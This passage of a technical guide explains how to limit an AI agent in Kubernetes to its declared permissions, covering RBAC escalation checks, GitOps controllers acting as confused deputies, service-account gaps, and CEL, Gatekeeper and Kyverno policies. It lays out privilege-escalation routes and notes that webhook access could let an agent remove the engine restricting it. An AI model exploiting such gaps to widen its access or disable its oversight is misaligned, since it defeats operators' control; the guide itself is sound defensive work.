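Nobody can change the `roleRef` of an existing binding, and Kubernetes gives two reasons. First, an administrator can let someone manage the list of accounts in a binding without letting them change the role. Second, a different role calls for a new decision about everyone on the list. Suppose a binding gives `read-logs` to five agents and one of them needs `edit`. If Dana could change the role in that binding, the other four would get `edit` too. Having to delete the binding and create a new one gives her a reason to reconsider who should be on the list.

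`kubectl auth reconcile` deletes and recreates bindings when their role has to change, so a pipeline that runs it can switch all five agents to the new role without anyone rereading the list.

A binding names the same role for as long as it exists, but the accounts in the binding and the permissions in the role can both change. An admission policy therefore has to cover updates to bindings and roles.

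### The triage agent with two requesters

The Role in the earlier example granted the seven permissions that the triage agent's owner declared, plus `create` on `pods`. Suppose Dana can write Roles and RoleBindings in `support`, and her only other permissions are the seven declared ones. Ordinary authorization lets her create Roles, but the API server then refuses this one because she has neither `create` on `pods` nor `escalate`. If an administrator had already created the Role, the API server would still refuse Dana's RoleBinding to it, because she has neither `create` on `pods` nor `bind`.

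If a deployment pipeline with `cluster-admin` rights submits the same Role and RoleBinding, the API server accepts both because `cluster-admin` allows any action on any resource. The agent then gets `create` on `pods` and, through it, the 12 permissions of `deployer`.

The outcome depends on what else the requester may do. In the table below, every requester may write Roles in `support`.

| Requester's other permissions | Role with the seven declared permissions | Role with `create` on `pods` added |
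|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | Refused |
| The seven declared permissions | Accepted | Refused |
| `edit` in `support` | Accepted | Accepted |
| `cluster-admin` | Accepted | Accepted |

A gate based on the declaration would accept every Role in the middle column and refuse every Role in the last one. The escalation check gives a different answer in three of the eight cases. It refuses a correct Role from a developer with few permissions, and it accepts an excessive one from anyone who can already create pods. It agrees with the declaration-based gate in both columns only when the requester's permissions match the declared ones.

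The check compares the grant only with the requester's permissions, which is enough for its purpose of stopping people from raising their own privileges by editing roles and bindings. It doesn't compare the grant with the declaration, so limiting an agent to its declared privileges requires a separate rule.

### Controllers that apply other people's files

In GitOps, developers put their specifications in a Git repository, and a controller in the cluster reads and applies them. Because the controller makes the request, the API server checks the controller's permissions instead of the developer's. This can make the controller a confused deputy, like the agent that follows a stranger's instructions. A developer who isn't allowed to bind a broad role can put the binding in the repository, and the controller will create it for her.

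Flux, a widely used GitOps tool, applies files with `cluster-admin` rights by default, which its documentation calls convenient where all users are trusted. According to Flux's *Security Best Practices*, only the two controllers that apply Kustomize and Helm files (two common formats for Kubernetes configuration) have these rights. But Flux also gives the built-in `edit` role access to Flux objects by default. On a cluster without further restrictions, any person or agent with `edit` in `support` could therefore use a Flux object there to deploy files with the rights of a cluster administrator. The agent's reachable privilege would then be the whole cluster.

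Another GitOps tool, Argo CD, has a similar default. Its documentation page *Application Sync using impersonation* gives the example of an installation that manages ten applications, one of which needs administrator rights. Argo CD must then have those rights, and it also uses them to deploy the other nine. According to the page, malicious tenants could gain administrator access this way, and Argo CD's own restrictions on what each application may do are not secure enough.

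Package installers have the same problem. Operator Lifecycle Manager (OLM) installs operators and other extensions from a catalog. OLM's original version had full `cluster-admin` permissions so that it could install any package, according to Red Hat's *ClusterExtension uses service account provided in spec to manage content*. OKD's *Operator Controller* shows that in the newer version, a ClusterExtension object describes each installation and names the service account to use for it.

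This change moved the problem to the choice of account. Red Hat notes that someone who can create ClusterExtensions can choose a namespace that already contains an account with `cluster-admin` rights. Administrators also struggle to prepare a narrower account, because they can't know which permissions a package needs until OLM has selected it and applied its configuration.

A draft of OLM's *Permission Model* drops separate accounts and has the controller run with `cluster-admin` rights. It states that creating a ClusterExtension is equivalent to having those rights, so only cluster administrators should be able to do it. An agent's declaration should therefore never include write access to ClusterExtensions, even though the permission looks like one for installing add-ons.

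### Separate identities for deployers

The simplest remedy is to give each team's pipeline its own service account, with permissions only in that team's namespaces. A mistake in one team's files then can't grant access to another team's namespace, because the pipeline's account isn't allowed to write roles or bindings there.

This doesn't fix the triage agent's Role. A pipeline that deploys agents has to create pods, or objects that create pods. If it has `create` on `pods` and can write Roles, the check lets it grant that permission to the agent. Separate identities limit how far an excessive grant can reach, but the pipeline can still give an agent any permission it needs for its own work, even if the agent shouldn't have it.

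A shared controller can achieve the same separation through impersonation. In Flux, an object can name a service account, which Flux impersonates when it applies the files. Administrators of shared clusters can set a default account for objects that don't name one. Flux's recommended setting is the `default` account of the team's namespace, which has no permissions. If a developer forgets to name an account, the deployment fails instead of running with `cluster-admin` rights.

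According to Argo CD's *Feature Maturity*, this kind of impersonation was introduced in version 2.13.0 and is now in beta. It is off by default. Administrators who turn it on list a service account for each destination, and Argo CD uses the first entry that matches, so any catch-all entry belongs at the end. If nothing matches, the deployment fails, unless administrators have enabled a setting, meant for gradual migration, that lets Argo CD use its own account instead. If they leave that setting on after the migration, any project without a matching entry still deploys with Argo CD's own rights.

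Both tools impersonate an account that belongs to a team or a destination, so everyone who can change the team's repository can use all of that account's permissions. A pipeline that developers log in to could impersonate the individual submitter instead. The API server would then check Dana's permissions as though she had used `kubectl` herself, and the audit log would record both her name and the pipeline's. The pipeline's permission to impersonate should name the allowed developers and leave out administrators and `system:masters`. Otherwise, anyone who controls the pipeline could impersonate an identity with more permissions than Dana's.

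Impersonation doesn't reduce the controller's own permissions. Flux uses its `cluster-admin` rights to impersonate other accounts, and an attacker who takes over the controller can use those rights directly. Administrators can reduce this risk in Argo CD by limiting the controller's write access to chosen namespaces and resources, but Argo CD still needs to read resources across the cluster.

### Workloads that run as another account

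Even if every requester has a suitably narrow identity, the escalation check covers only roles and bindings, not the `serviceAccountName` field of a pod. Dana would need all the permissions in `deployer`'s role, or the `bind` verb, to bind that role to the triage agent. But to run the agent as `deployer`, she needs only permission to create pods in `support`, either directly or through a Deployment, a Job or any other object that creates pods. This changes no role or binding, so it doesn't trigger the escalation check.

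OLM's problem with ClusterExtensions has the same cause. A user who can specify the account that other software runs under can use that account's permissions without holding any of them.

This gap also limits the protection a dedicated service account provides. Kubernetes recommends granting a role to an account for one application rather than to the namespace's `default` account or to every account in the namespace. A dedicated account keeps other programs from getting the agent's permissions by accident, but people who can create pods in that namespace can still choose the account deliberately. If an administrator gives all service accounts full access to the cluster, anyone who can create a pod anywhere in it has full access too.

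Old bindings can have a similar effect. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a new user with the same name as a deleted one inherits the deleted user's permissions. Bindings identify service accounts by name and namespace, so the same applies to an agent's account. If an operator deletes `triage-agent` but leaves its bindings in place, any new account with that name in the `support` namespace gets the old permissions. Whoever creates the account doesn't have to write a role or a binding, so the escalation check doesn't apply.

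RBAC can't restrict which service accounts a requester's pods may use. Operators can keep powerful accounts in namespaces where neither developers nor agents may create workloads. They can also delete an agent's bindings when they delete its account. If accounts have to share a namespace, an admission policy can check each pod's `serviceAccountName` against the declaration.

### Which escalation permissions an agent should hold

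The escalation check also allows requesters to pass on permissions that can be used to gain others. Someone who has `edit` and may write Roles can let an agent list every Secret in the namespace. The people who approve declarations therefore have to decide which of these permissions an agent may have. The right-hand column below is a suggested starting point.

| Permission | What it yields | Should an agent hold it? |
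|---|---|---|
| Reading Secrets | Passwords, keys and any stored service account tokens | Only `get`, on named Secrets |
| Creating workloads | The permissions of every service account in the namespace, and whatever its pods can mount | Only in a namespace set aside for it |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | A token for an existing account | Rarely, and only for named accounts |
| Requesting and approving client certificates | A login under any name | Never both |
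| `create` on PersistentVolumes | Access to a machine's file system | No |
| Writing webhook configurations | Copies of objects as the cluster admits them, and the power to alter them | Never |
| `patch` on namespaces | Weaker pod security or different network rules | No |
| `impersonate` | Everything the other identity may do | No, but a constrained form may be acceptable |
| `bind` | The permissions of the roles it covers | Only to deploy other agents, on named roles |
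| `escalate` | Any permission at that scope | Never |

If an agent needs one known password, the operator can mount the Secret that contains it in the agent's pod and list that Secret in the declaration. The agent then doesn't need permission to read Secrets through the API.

RBAC can restrict `create` by name on subresources such as `serviceaccounts/token`, so an operator can let an agent issue tokens for a single account. The agent's reachable privilege then includes that account's permissions.

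Certificate signing requires permission to `create` certificate signing requests and to `update` their approval, for the signer that issues client certificates. Someone with both permissions can obtain a certificate in any name, including that of a Kubernetes system component, and log in with it. An agent that helps with certificates could prepare the requests, as long as a person approves them.

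An agent can request storage through a PersistentVolumeClaim without choosing the underlying disk or directory. The Kubernetes documentation recommends that only trusted operators and the cluster's own provisioning components create PersistentVolumes.

Control over webhook configurations is especially dangerous because it could let an agent remove the policy engine that limits its own deployments. Access to `nodes/proxy` is also especially dangerous because it bypasses admission control.

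Some agents may still need one of these permissions, for instance to repair failed deployments. Kubernetes recommends running such powerful pods on as few machines as possible, and away from untrusted or publicly exposed pods. This advice is hard to follow for an agent that reads tickets or logs written by strangers, because its pod is both powerful and exposed. The operator could instead give the powerful permission to a conventional program that carries out a few fixed operations, and allow the agent only to request them.

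## Writing the comparison as a policy inside the API server

The escalation check compares a role with the requester's own permissions. To compare the role with the agent's declaration, an operator has to write a rule, which Kubernetes can run inside the API server as a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* presents this feature, stable since version 1.30, as an alternative to validating webhooks. The rules don't depend on an outside service, so they work whenever the API server does.

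### The policy and its binding

A policy has no effect without a second object, a ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding, which is unrelated to RBAC's RoleBinding. The policy contains the rules, and the policy binding determines where they apply and what happens when an object breaks one. An optional third object, the parameter, supplies values such as an account name, so that the same rules can serve agents with different declarations.

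Operators write each rule as a single true-or-false expression in the Common Expression Language (CEL), whose syntax resembles C and JavaScript. For example, `object.spec.replicas <= 5` limits a Deployment to five copies. The variable `object` holds the submitted object, and `oldObject` holds the stored version, if there is one. `request` includes the requester's identity, `namespaceObject` is the namespace the object belongs to, and `params` is the parameter. `authorizer` lets an expression query permissions.

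Two filters select the requests that a policy examines. `matchConstraints` lists object types and operations, and `matchConditions` can narrow the selection with up to 64 CEL expressions. If any expression is false, the API server skips the policy. A match condition therefore works as an exemption, and neither it nor an exemption inside the rules should depend on anything the requester controls. The Kubernetes documentation includes an example policy about image names that exempts any Deployment with the label `exempt: "true"`. If a policy about privileges had the same exemption, Dana could add the label herself to avoid the check.

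The policy binding lists one or more actions for objects that break a rule:

- `Deny` refuses the request.
- `Warn` admits the request and sends the client a warning.
- `Audit` records the failure in the request's audit event.

`Deny` and `Warn` can't be combined, but either can go with `Audit`. An operator can start a new policy with `[Warn, Audit]`, see which existing deployments it would have refused, and then switch to `[Deny, Audit]`.

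If several policies, policy bindings or parameters apply to a request, the object has to pass every one. Adding another policy binding can tighten the rules but can't relax them.

### Step 1: limit the roles a binding may name

This policy allows the triage agent to receive one role, `read-logs`, in one namespace, `support`.

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
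metadata:
  name: triage-agent-roles.example.com
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["rbac.authorization.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["rolebindings", "clusterrolebindings"]
  variables:
  - name: includesAgent
    expression: >-
      has(object.subjects) && object.subjects.exists(s, s.name in [
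      'triage-agent',
      'system:serviceaccount:support:triage-agent',
      'system:serviceaccounts:support'])
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      !variables.includesAgent || (object.kind == 'RoleBinding'
      && namespaceObject.metadata.name == 'support'
      && object.roleRef.kind == 'Role'
      && object.roleRef.name == 'read-logs')
    message: triage-agent may receive only the Role read-logs in support
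---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: triage-agent-roles
spec:
  policyName: triage-agent-roles.example.com
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
```

The variable `includesAgent` is true if the binding gives its role to the agent. Its list has three entries because a binding can do this through the service account's short name, its full username, or the group of all service accounts in `support`. The validation passes any binding that doesn't include the agent. For one that does, all four conditions in the brackets must hold.

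The policy refuses the risky edits from the first example, such as pointing `roleRef` to the ClusterRole `edit` or using a ClusterRoleBinding. It refuses them from everyone, including a pipeline with `cluster-admin` rights, because the expression doesn't check who made the request. It also covers a RoleBinding in another namespace, such as `billing`, that names the agent. Because the list uses the short name, the same rule also applies to a different account called `triage-agent` in another namespace, so the policy errs towards refusing too much.

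The list leaves out two larger groups that the agent belongs to, `system:serviceaccounts` and `system:authenticated`. Kubernetes binds some of its own default roles to these groups, and listing them would make the policy block changes to those bindings. An operator has to review bindings to these groups separately.

### Step 2: require the declared service account

The second policy applies to pods. Its main parts are:

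```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      has(object.spec.serviceAccountName)
      && object.spec.serviceAccountName == 'triage-agent'
    message: pods in support must run as triage-agent
```

The policy doesn't need to match updates, because Kubernetes doesn't allow anyone to change the service account of an existing pod. Its policy binding limits it to one namespace:

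```yaml
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: support
```

Kubernetes itself sets this label on every namespace. If the policy relied on a label that people choose, such as `environment: test` in the documentation's example, anyone with `patch` permission on a namespace could exempt it from the policy by removing the label.

The rule applies to every pod in `support`, so programs that run as `deployer` have to move to another namespace. A narrower rule could check for the agent's image or a label on the pod, but it would miss the pod if Dana copied the image to a different address or left out the label. Reserving the namespace for the agent removes the need to identify the agent's pods.

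If Dana submits a Deployment instead of a pod, this policy examines only the pods that Kubernetes then tries to create from it. If the Deployment names the wrong account, it will exist but none of its pods will start. To show Dana the error immediately, an operator can add a similar rule for Deployments, where the field is `object.spec.template.spec.serviceAccountName`.

### Step 3: refuse host access and unneeded tokens

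More validations in the same policy can refuse the most direct ways to reach the host machine.

```yaml
  - expression: >-
      !object.spec.?hostNetwork.orValue(false)
      && !object.spec.?hostPID.orValue(false)
      && !object.spec.?hostIPC.orValue(false)
    message: pods in support may not share the host's namespaces
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v, !has(v.hostPath))
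    message: pods in support may not mount host directories
  - expression: >-
      [object.spec.containers, object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])]
      .all(group, group.all(c,
      !c.?securityContext.?privileged.orValue(false)))
    message: pods in support may not run privileged containers
```

Pods usually leave these fields out. The notation `.?` reads a field that may be absent, and `orValue` supplies a default. Kubernetes has included this notation since version 1.29. The first rule covers the machine's network, process list and channels for communication between processes. The third covers ordinary containers and init containers, which run before the others start.

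These rules don't cover every restriction in the Baseline level of the Pod Security Standards, such as its limits on added capabilities, so the namespace should enforce that level as well. They also can't check the storage behind a PersistentVolumeClaim, because the pod contains only the claim's name, even if that storage is a directory on the host.

The triage agent needs its token, because it reads logs through the API. An agent that only calls a ticketing system doesn't, and one more validation can refuse it:

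```yaml
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v,
      v.?projected.?sources.orValue([]).all(s,
      !has(s.serviceAccountToken)))
    message: this agent may not have a service account token
```

The API server runs this policy on the finished pod, after Kubernetes has added its default token volume, so the policy refuses the pod if Dana forgets `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. It also refuses a token volume that someone wrote into the pod by hand, which a rule that checked only for that setting would miss. This includes volumes with tokens meant for a cloud provider. The policy doesn't catch an older kind of token stored in a Secret, so the pod's Secrets need their own rule.

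### Keeping the declaration in a parameter object

The policies so far have the agent's account and role written into them. For a second agent, an operator would have to copy and edit every rule. A parameter object avoids this and gives approvers one object to review. The operator first defines a custom type, here called `AgentDeclaration`, and then creates one object per agent:

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.example.com/v1
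kind: AgentDeclaration
metadata:
  name: triage-agent
  namespace: agent-declarations
serviceAccount: triage-agent
callsKubernetesAPI: true
permissions:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

The pod policy names the type and reads its fields through `params`:

```yaml
  paramKind:
    apiVersion: agents.example.com/v1
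    kind: AgentDeclaration
  validations:
  - expression: "params != null"
    message: no declaration is attached to this policy
  - expression: >-
      has(object.spec.serviceAccountName)
      && object.spec.serviceAccountName == params.serviceAccount
    message: the pod must run as the declared service account
```

The policy binding selects the object:

```yaml
  paramRef:
    name: triage-agent
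    namespace: agent-declarations
    parameterNotFoundAction: Deny
```

The token rule can start with `params.callsKubernetesAPI ||`, so it applies only to agents that don't call the API. A second agent then needs a declaration and a policy binding for its own namespace, but no new rules.

#### If the declaration is missing

If someone deletes the declaration or misspells its name in the policy binding, the result depends on `parameterNotFoundAction`, which must be set. `Allow` treats the missing object as a successful check, so anyone who can delete the declaration could switch the policy off. With `Deny`, the API server follows the policy's `failurePolicy`, refusing the pod if that field is `Fail` and admitting it if the field is `Ignore`.

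The documentation isn't entirely consistent about `Allow`. According to the main page, it applies whenever the API server finds no parameter, but according to the Kubernetes reference for policy bindings, a missing named object is a configuration error, to which `failurePolicy` applies. With `Deny` and `Fail` both set, the API server refuses the request in either case.

If the policy binding has no `paramRef`, `params` is null. The first validation above checks for this case, as the documentation recommends.

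#### Who may write the declaration

If Dana could edit `AgentDeclaration` objects, she could change `serviceAccount` to `deployer` and submit a matching pod, so the example keeps those objects in a namespace where she has no roles.

Leaving `namespace` out of `paramRef` would undo this, because the API server would then look for the parameter in the request's namespace. That suits teams that set their own limits on something harmless, but the triage agent's requests are in `support`, where Dana may have write access. The risk is greater if the parameter is a ConfigMap, which Kubernetes also permits, because the built-in `edit` role allows writing ConfigMaps.

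Per-namespace parameters can also cause an outage. According to Kubernetes' *ParamRef*, they lead to an error if the policy binding matches an object that belongs to no namespace. The policy in step 1 matches ClusterRoleBindings, which are such objects. A namespace selector wouldn't exclude them, because according to the OKD reference it never skips cluster-scoped objects other than namespaces. With `failurePolicy: Fail`, nobody could create a ClusterRoleBinding.

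A policy binding can select parameters by label instead of by name. The object then has to satisfy every parameter with that label, so an extra declaration can't widen the agent's access. But someone who can remove the label from a strict declaration can exclude that declaration from the comparison, so selecting by name is simpler to protect.

The policies and policy bindings need the same protection as the declarations. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can't match either type, so RBAC has to protect them, unless the operator uses policies loaded from disk. According to the Kubernetes API reference, they are exempt because a bad policy could otherwise put the cluster into a state that nobody could repair through the API.

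### A binding contains a role's name but not its rules

Step 1 admits a RoleBinding to `read-logs` because of the role's name. The binding doesn't contain the role's rules, and CEL has no function for fetching another object. If Dana adds `create` on `pods` to `read-logs`, the binding doesn't change and still passes.

#### Checking the role when someone writes it

An operator can cover this with a third policy, which compares the role's rules with the declaration whenever someone creates or updates the role. It uses the same `paramKind`, and its policy binding uses the same `paramRef` and namespace selector.

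```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["rbac.authorization.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["roles"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: agent-role
    expression: "object.metadata.name == 'read-logs'"
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      object.rules.all(r, r.apiGroups.all(g,
      r.resources.all(x, r.verbs.all(v,
      params.permissions.exists(p, g in p.apiGroups
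      && x in p.resources && v in p.verbs)))))
    message: read-logs has a permission that the agent's owner did not declare
```

The nested `all` calls go through every combination of API group, resource and verb in the role. For each one, `exists` looks for a declared rule that includes it. This is the subset test G ⊆ D for a single role. The triage agent's seven declared permissions pass. Dana's version of the role has an eighth, `create` on `pods`, and the API server refuses the role because neither declared rule contains that verb.

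The policy rejects Dana's version even when the requester has `edit` or `cluster-admin`, whereas the escalation check would allow it. Both checks apply, so a developer who lacks the seven permissions still can't write the correct role.

The expression treats an asterisk as ordinary text. A granted `*` passes only if the declaration also has `*`, which is right, but a declared `*` doesn't cover a granted `get`. This is stricter than RBAC, but it does no harm if declarations avoid wildcards. The expression also ignores `resourceNames`, so it would accept access to all ConfigMaps even if the declaration allowed only one. Declarations that use resource names need an extra condition in the expression.

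The larger gap is that admission policies check only new writes, so a version of `read-logs` stored before the policy existed keeps its rules until someone writes it again. The same applies to old bindings. An operator adding these policies to a working cluster should first list the agent's existing roles and bindings and compare them with the declaration by hand.

The policy for bindings may be able to read the role's rules through its parameters, which can be native Kubernetes types. An empty selector picks every object of the chosen type. If the type is `Role` and `paramRef` sets no namespace, the API server should evaluate each new RoleBinding against every Role in the binding's namespace, and the expression could test the one whose name matches `roleRef`. The documentation doesn't show this use, so it needs testing first. A policy has only one parameter type, so the operator would have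 to write the declared permissions into the expression, and ClusterRoles would need a policy of their own. The design proposal for these policies, Kubernetes' *KEP-3488*, also cautions that information about other objects can be stale. Some external policy engines can look up other objects more directly.

#### Querying the service account's permissions

Instead of reading roles, a policy can query the API server's authorizers about a particular action. These two validations, added to the pod policy, refuse the agent if its account can list Secrets in `support`:

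```yaml
  - expression: >-
      !authorizer.serviceAccount('support', 'triage-agent')
      .group('').resource('secrets').namespace('support')
      .check('list').allowed()
    message: triage-agent can list Secrets in support
  - expression: >-
      !authorizer.serviceAccount('support', 'triage-agent')
      .group('').resource('secrets').namespace('support')
      .check('list').errored()
    message: the API server could not check triage-agent's permissions
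```

Without the call to `serviceAccount`, the query checks the requester's privileges instead of the agent's. A policy can query any service account, but it can't query arbitrary users by name. In the code review for Kubernetes' *KEP-3488*, a reviewer suggested this restriction because checks on service accounts had worked well before, while letting policies name any user might encourage uses that the developers wanted to discourage.

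The call to `group` is also necessary, with an empty string for the core API group. The function definitions in Kubernetes' *package library* require it, although one example in the Kubernetes documentation calls `resource` directly after `serviceAccount`.

The second validation handles authorizer failures, such as when an outside service doesn't respond. In that case `allowed()` returns false, so the first validation passes and would admit the pod. `failurePolicy` doesn't help, because the expression itself ran without an error.

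Unlike the check on roles, the query covers every role the account holds at that moment, including ClusterRoles and roles granted through old bindings or the service account groups. If someone gave all service accounts in `support` access to Secrets last year, the query will find that access.

It can also miss a good deal, most importantly because the API server runs the query only when someone submits a pod. If an administrator binds a new role to `triage-agent` the next day, the running agent can use that role immediately, without another check. Step 1 would refuse such a binding if it named the agent directly, which is a good reason to use both.

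Moving the query into the policy for bindings probably wouldn't solve this. In the source code from Kubernetes (2023), the query goes to the same authorizers that decide ordinary requests. A binding still in admission isn't stored yet, so the authorizers would check the agent's permissions without the new role.

Each query also covers only one verb and one resource, either in one namespace or, with `namespace('')`, across the cluster. A RoleBinding that lets the agent read Secrets in `billing` would go unnoticed unless the policy's author had included a query for reading Secrets in that namespace. The policy is therefore a deny-list of actions and can't show that the agent has no privileges beyond those declared. A long list may also slow pod creation, because the Kubernetes documentation warns that these checks can be resource-intensive, particularly on clusters that call an outside service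 for authorization.

Finally, the query leaves out the `system:authenticated` group. Kubernetes' *util.go* (2014) constructs the service account's identity with only its two service account groups. According to Kubernetes' *Authenticating*, the API server also places the agent in `system:authenticated` when it makes a real request. If a ClusterRoleBinding allowed that group to list Secrets, the agent could list them, but the query would apparently return false. Step 1 doesn't cover this group either, so the operator's separate review has to cover it.

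### Errors and the failure policy

A CEL expression that reads an absent field produces an error instead of true or false. The API server treats the error as a failed check if the policy's `failurePolicy` is `Fail`, the default, and disregards it if the setting is `Ignore`.

The rule `object.spec.automountServiceAccountToken == false` is meant for an agent that shouldn't have a token. If Dana leaves the field out, as most people do, the expression produces an error. Under `Ignore`, the API server admits the pod, and Kubernetes mounts the token by default despite the rule. Under `Fail`, the API server refuses the pod, but with an error about a missing field instead of a useful explanation.

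`Fail` can also cause problems. With the rule `object.spec.hostNetwork == false`, the API server would refuse nearly all ordinary pods because they don't have the `hostNetwork` field. The remedy in both cases is to handle the absent field in the expression, with `has()` or `.?`, and to keep `Fail` for unforeseen errors.

The table gives the outcome for a policy binding with `Deny`, assuming that nothing else refuses the request.

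| Event | `Fail` | `Ignore` |
|---|---|---|
| A validation is false | Refused | Refused |
| A validation produces an error | Refused | Admitted |
| A match condition is false | Admitted | Admitted |
| A match condition produces an error and none is false | Refused | Admitted |
| The parameter is missing, with `parameterNotFoundAction: Deny` | Refused | Admitted |
| The parameter's type doesn't exist | Refused | Admitted |
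| The policy binding names a policy that doesn't exist | Admitted | Admitted |

As the last row shows, the API server ignores a policy binding whose `policyName` contains a typo, so the policy never runs and `Fail` has no effect. If the binding's only actions are `Warn` or `Audit`, the API server reports errors but admits the request, even under `Fail`.

Kubernetes limits the computation each evaluation can use, so an expression that needs too much can also fail. The nested comparison of roles and declarations needs more computation as the lists grow. The limit applies separately to each combination of policy, policy binding and parameter, so declarations for other agents don't count towards it.

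Kubernetes rejects a policy that has a syntax error. It only warns about misspelled fields and mismatched types, which it lists in the policy's `status.typeChecking`, and the policy still runs. The check covers at most ten object types and skips wildcards and custom types. In the triage policy, Kubernetes would warn about `object.serviceAccountName`, which is missing `spec`, but not about a misspelled `params.serviceAccount`, because `AgentDeclaration` is a custom type. That misspelling would make the API server refuse every pod in `support`.

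A server-side dry run can find such mistakes before they affect anyone. With `kubectl apply --dry-run=server`, the API server processes the request and applies these policies, but doesn't store the object. An operator can keep one specification that should pass and, for each rule, one that breaks it, and dry-run them all after every change to a policy or a declaration.

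## External policy engines and the privileges they hold

A native policy can read a RoleBinding but can't fetch the role it names. An external policy engine can fetch the role because it is a separate program with its own service account and can query the API server. Gatekeeper and Kyverno, two widely used engines, run as pods in the cluster and can compare the rules in a binding's role with an agent's declaration. But an engine that stops working can block changes to the cluster, and one with broad permissions may let the people who write its policies use those permissions.

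### How the API server calls an engine

An admission webhook consists of a configuration object and a program that answers requests. The object, for example a ValidatingWebhookConfiguration, specifies which requests the API server should send, where to send them, how long to wait, and what to do if no answer arrives.

Suppose the configuration covers RoleBindings and Dana submits one. The API server sends the engine an AdmissionReview message containing the binding, the operation and her identity. The engine evaluates the policies that match and returns a decision to allow or deny the request. A denial can include an explanation, which the API server passes on to Dana. Her request stays open until the API server receives the decision.

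The API server calls mutating webhooks one at a time, in alphabetical order of their configurations, so each receives the changes made by the one before. It calls validating webhooks all at once, so, according to Kyverno's documentation, a request waits only as long as the slowest one takes.

A webhook can cover four operations: create, update, delete and connect. A `patch` request arrives as an update, so it doesn't need its own rule. Connect includes opening a shell in a running pod with `kubectl exec`.

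### The comparison in Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper evaluates rules with Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine, and operators write the rules in OPA's language, Rego. Each rule has two parts. A ConstraintTemplate contains the logic and defines a new type of object. A constraint is an object of that type that turns the rule on, selects what the rule applies to and supplies values for the logic to use.

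A CEL validation describes what an acceptable object looks like. A Rego template describes violations, and Gatekeeper refuses an object if it finds one. This is the logic of a template for agents' role bindings:

```rego
package agentrole

includes_agent {
  input.review.object.subjects[_].name == input.parameters.subjects[_]
}

role = r {
  binding := input.review.object
  ns := binding.metadata.namespace
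  ns == input.parameters.namespace
  binding.roleRef.kind == "Role"
  stored := data.inventory.namespace[ns]["rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1"]
  r := stored.Role[binding.roleRef.name]
}

declared(group, resource, verb) {
  p := input.parameters.permissions[_]
  p.apiGroups[_] == group
  p.resources[_] == resource
  p.verbs[_] == verb
}

violation[{"msg": msg}] {
  includes_agent
  not role
  msg := "the agent may receive only a Role in its declared namespace"
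}

violation[{"msg": msg}] {
  includes_agent
  rule := role.rules[_]
  group := rule.apiGroups[_]
  resource := rule.resources[_]
  verb := rule.verbs[_]
  not declared(group, resource, verb)
  msg := "the role has a permission that the agent's owner did not declare"
}
```

The notation `[_]` means "any item in this list". `includes_agent` does the same job as `includesAgent` in the native policy. `role` looks up the role's contents in `data.inventory`, Gatekeeper's copy of selected cluster objects. The last violation rule looks for a permission that is in the role but not in the declaration.

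The constraint supplies the triage agent's declaration:

```yaml
apiVersion: constraints.gatekeeper.sh/v1beta1
kind: AgentRole
metadata:
  name: triage-agent
spec:
  match:
    kinds:
    - apiGroups: ["rbac.authorization.k8s.io"]
      kinds: ["RoleBinding", "ClusterRoleBinding"]
  parameters:
    namespace: support
    subjects:
    - triage-agent
    - system:serviceaccount:support:triage-agent
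    - system:serviceaccounts:support
    permissions:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      resources: ["pods", "events"]
      verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
    - apiGroups: [""]
      resources: ["pods/log"]
      verbs: ["get"]
```

Suppose someone added `create` on `pods` to the `read-logs` role a year ago, before any policy existed, and Dana now submits a new RoleBinding to that role. The native policy on bindings admits the RoleBinding because `read-logs` is the right name. Gatekeeper refuses it because one of the eight permissions in the stored role is undeclared.

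The first violation applies when `role` has no value. `role` has no value for a ClusterRoleBinding, a RoleBinding in another namespace, or a reference to a ClusterRole. It also has no value if the operator forgets to include Roles in the types that Gatekeeper copies, and then Gatekeeper refuses every binding for the agent. Like the CEL comparison of roles, this comparison treats an asterisk as ordinary text and ignores `resourceNames`.

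The constraint contains the declaration, so it needs the same protection as an `AgentDeclaration` object.

### The comparison in Kyverno

Kyverno needs no separate template, since each policy is one Kubernetes object. Many published examples use the older ClusterPolicy type, which Kyverno (2026) deprecated in version 1.19, released in August, and plans to remove in version 1.20, expected in November. For validation rules, ValidatingPolicy replaces ClusterPolicy. It uses CEL, has nearly the same layout as a native policy, and adds functions that native policies lack, including `resource.Get`, which fetches an object from the cluster.

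```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: ValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: triage-agent-role-contents
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["rbac.authorization.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["rolebindings"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: agent-binding-in-support
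    expression: >-
      object.metadata.namespace == 'support'
      && object.roleRef.kind == 'Role'
      && has(object.subjects) && object.subjects.exists(s, s.name in [
      'triage-agent',
      'system:serviceaccount:support:triage-agent',
      'system:serviceaccounts:support'])
  variables:
  - name: role
    expression: >-
      resource.Get('rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1', 'roles',
      'support', object.roleRef.name)
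  - name: declaration
    expression: >-
      resource.Get('agents.example.com/v1', 'agentdeclarations',
      'agent-declarations', 'triage-agent')
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.role.rules.all(r, r.apiGroups.all(g,
      r.resources.all(x, r.verbs.all(v,
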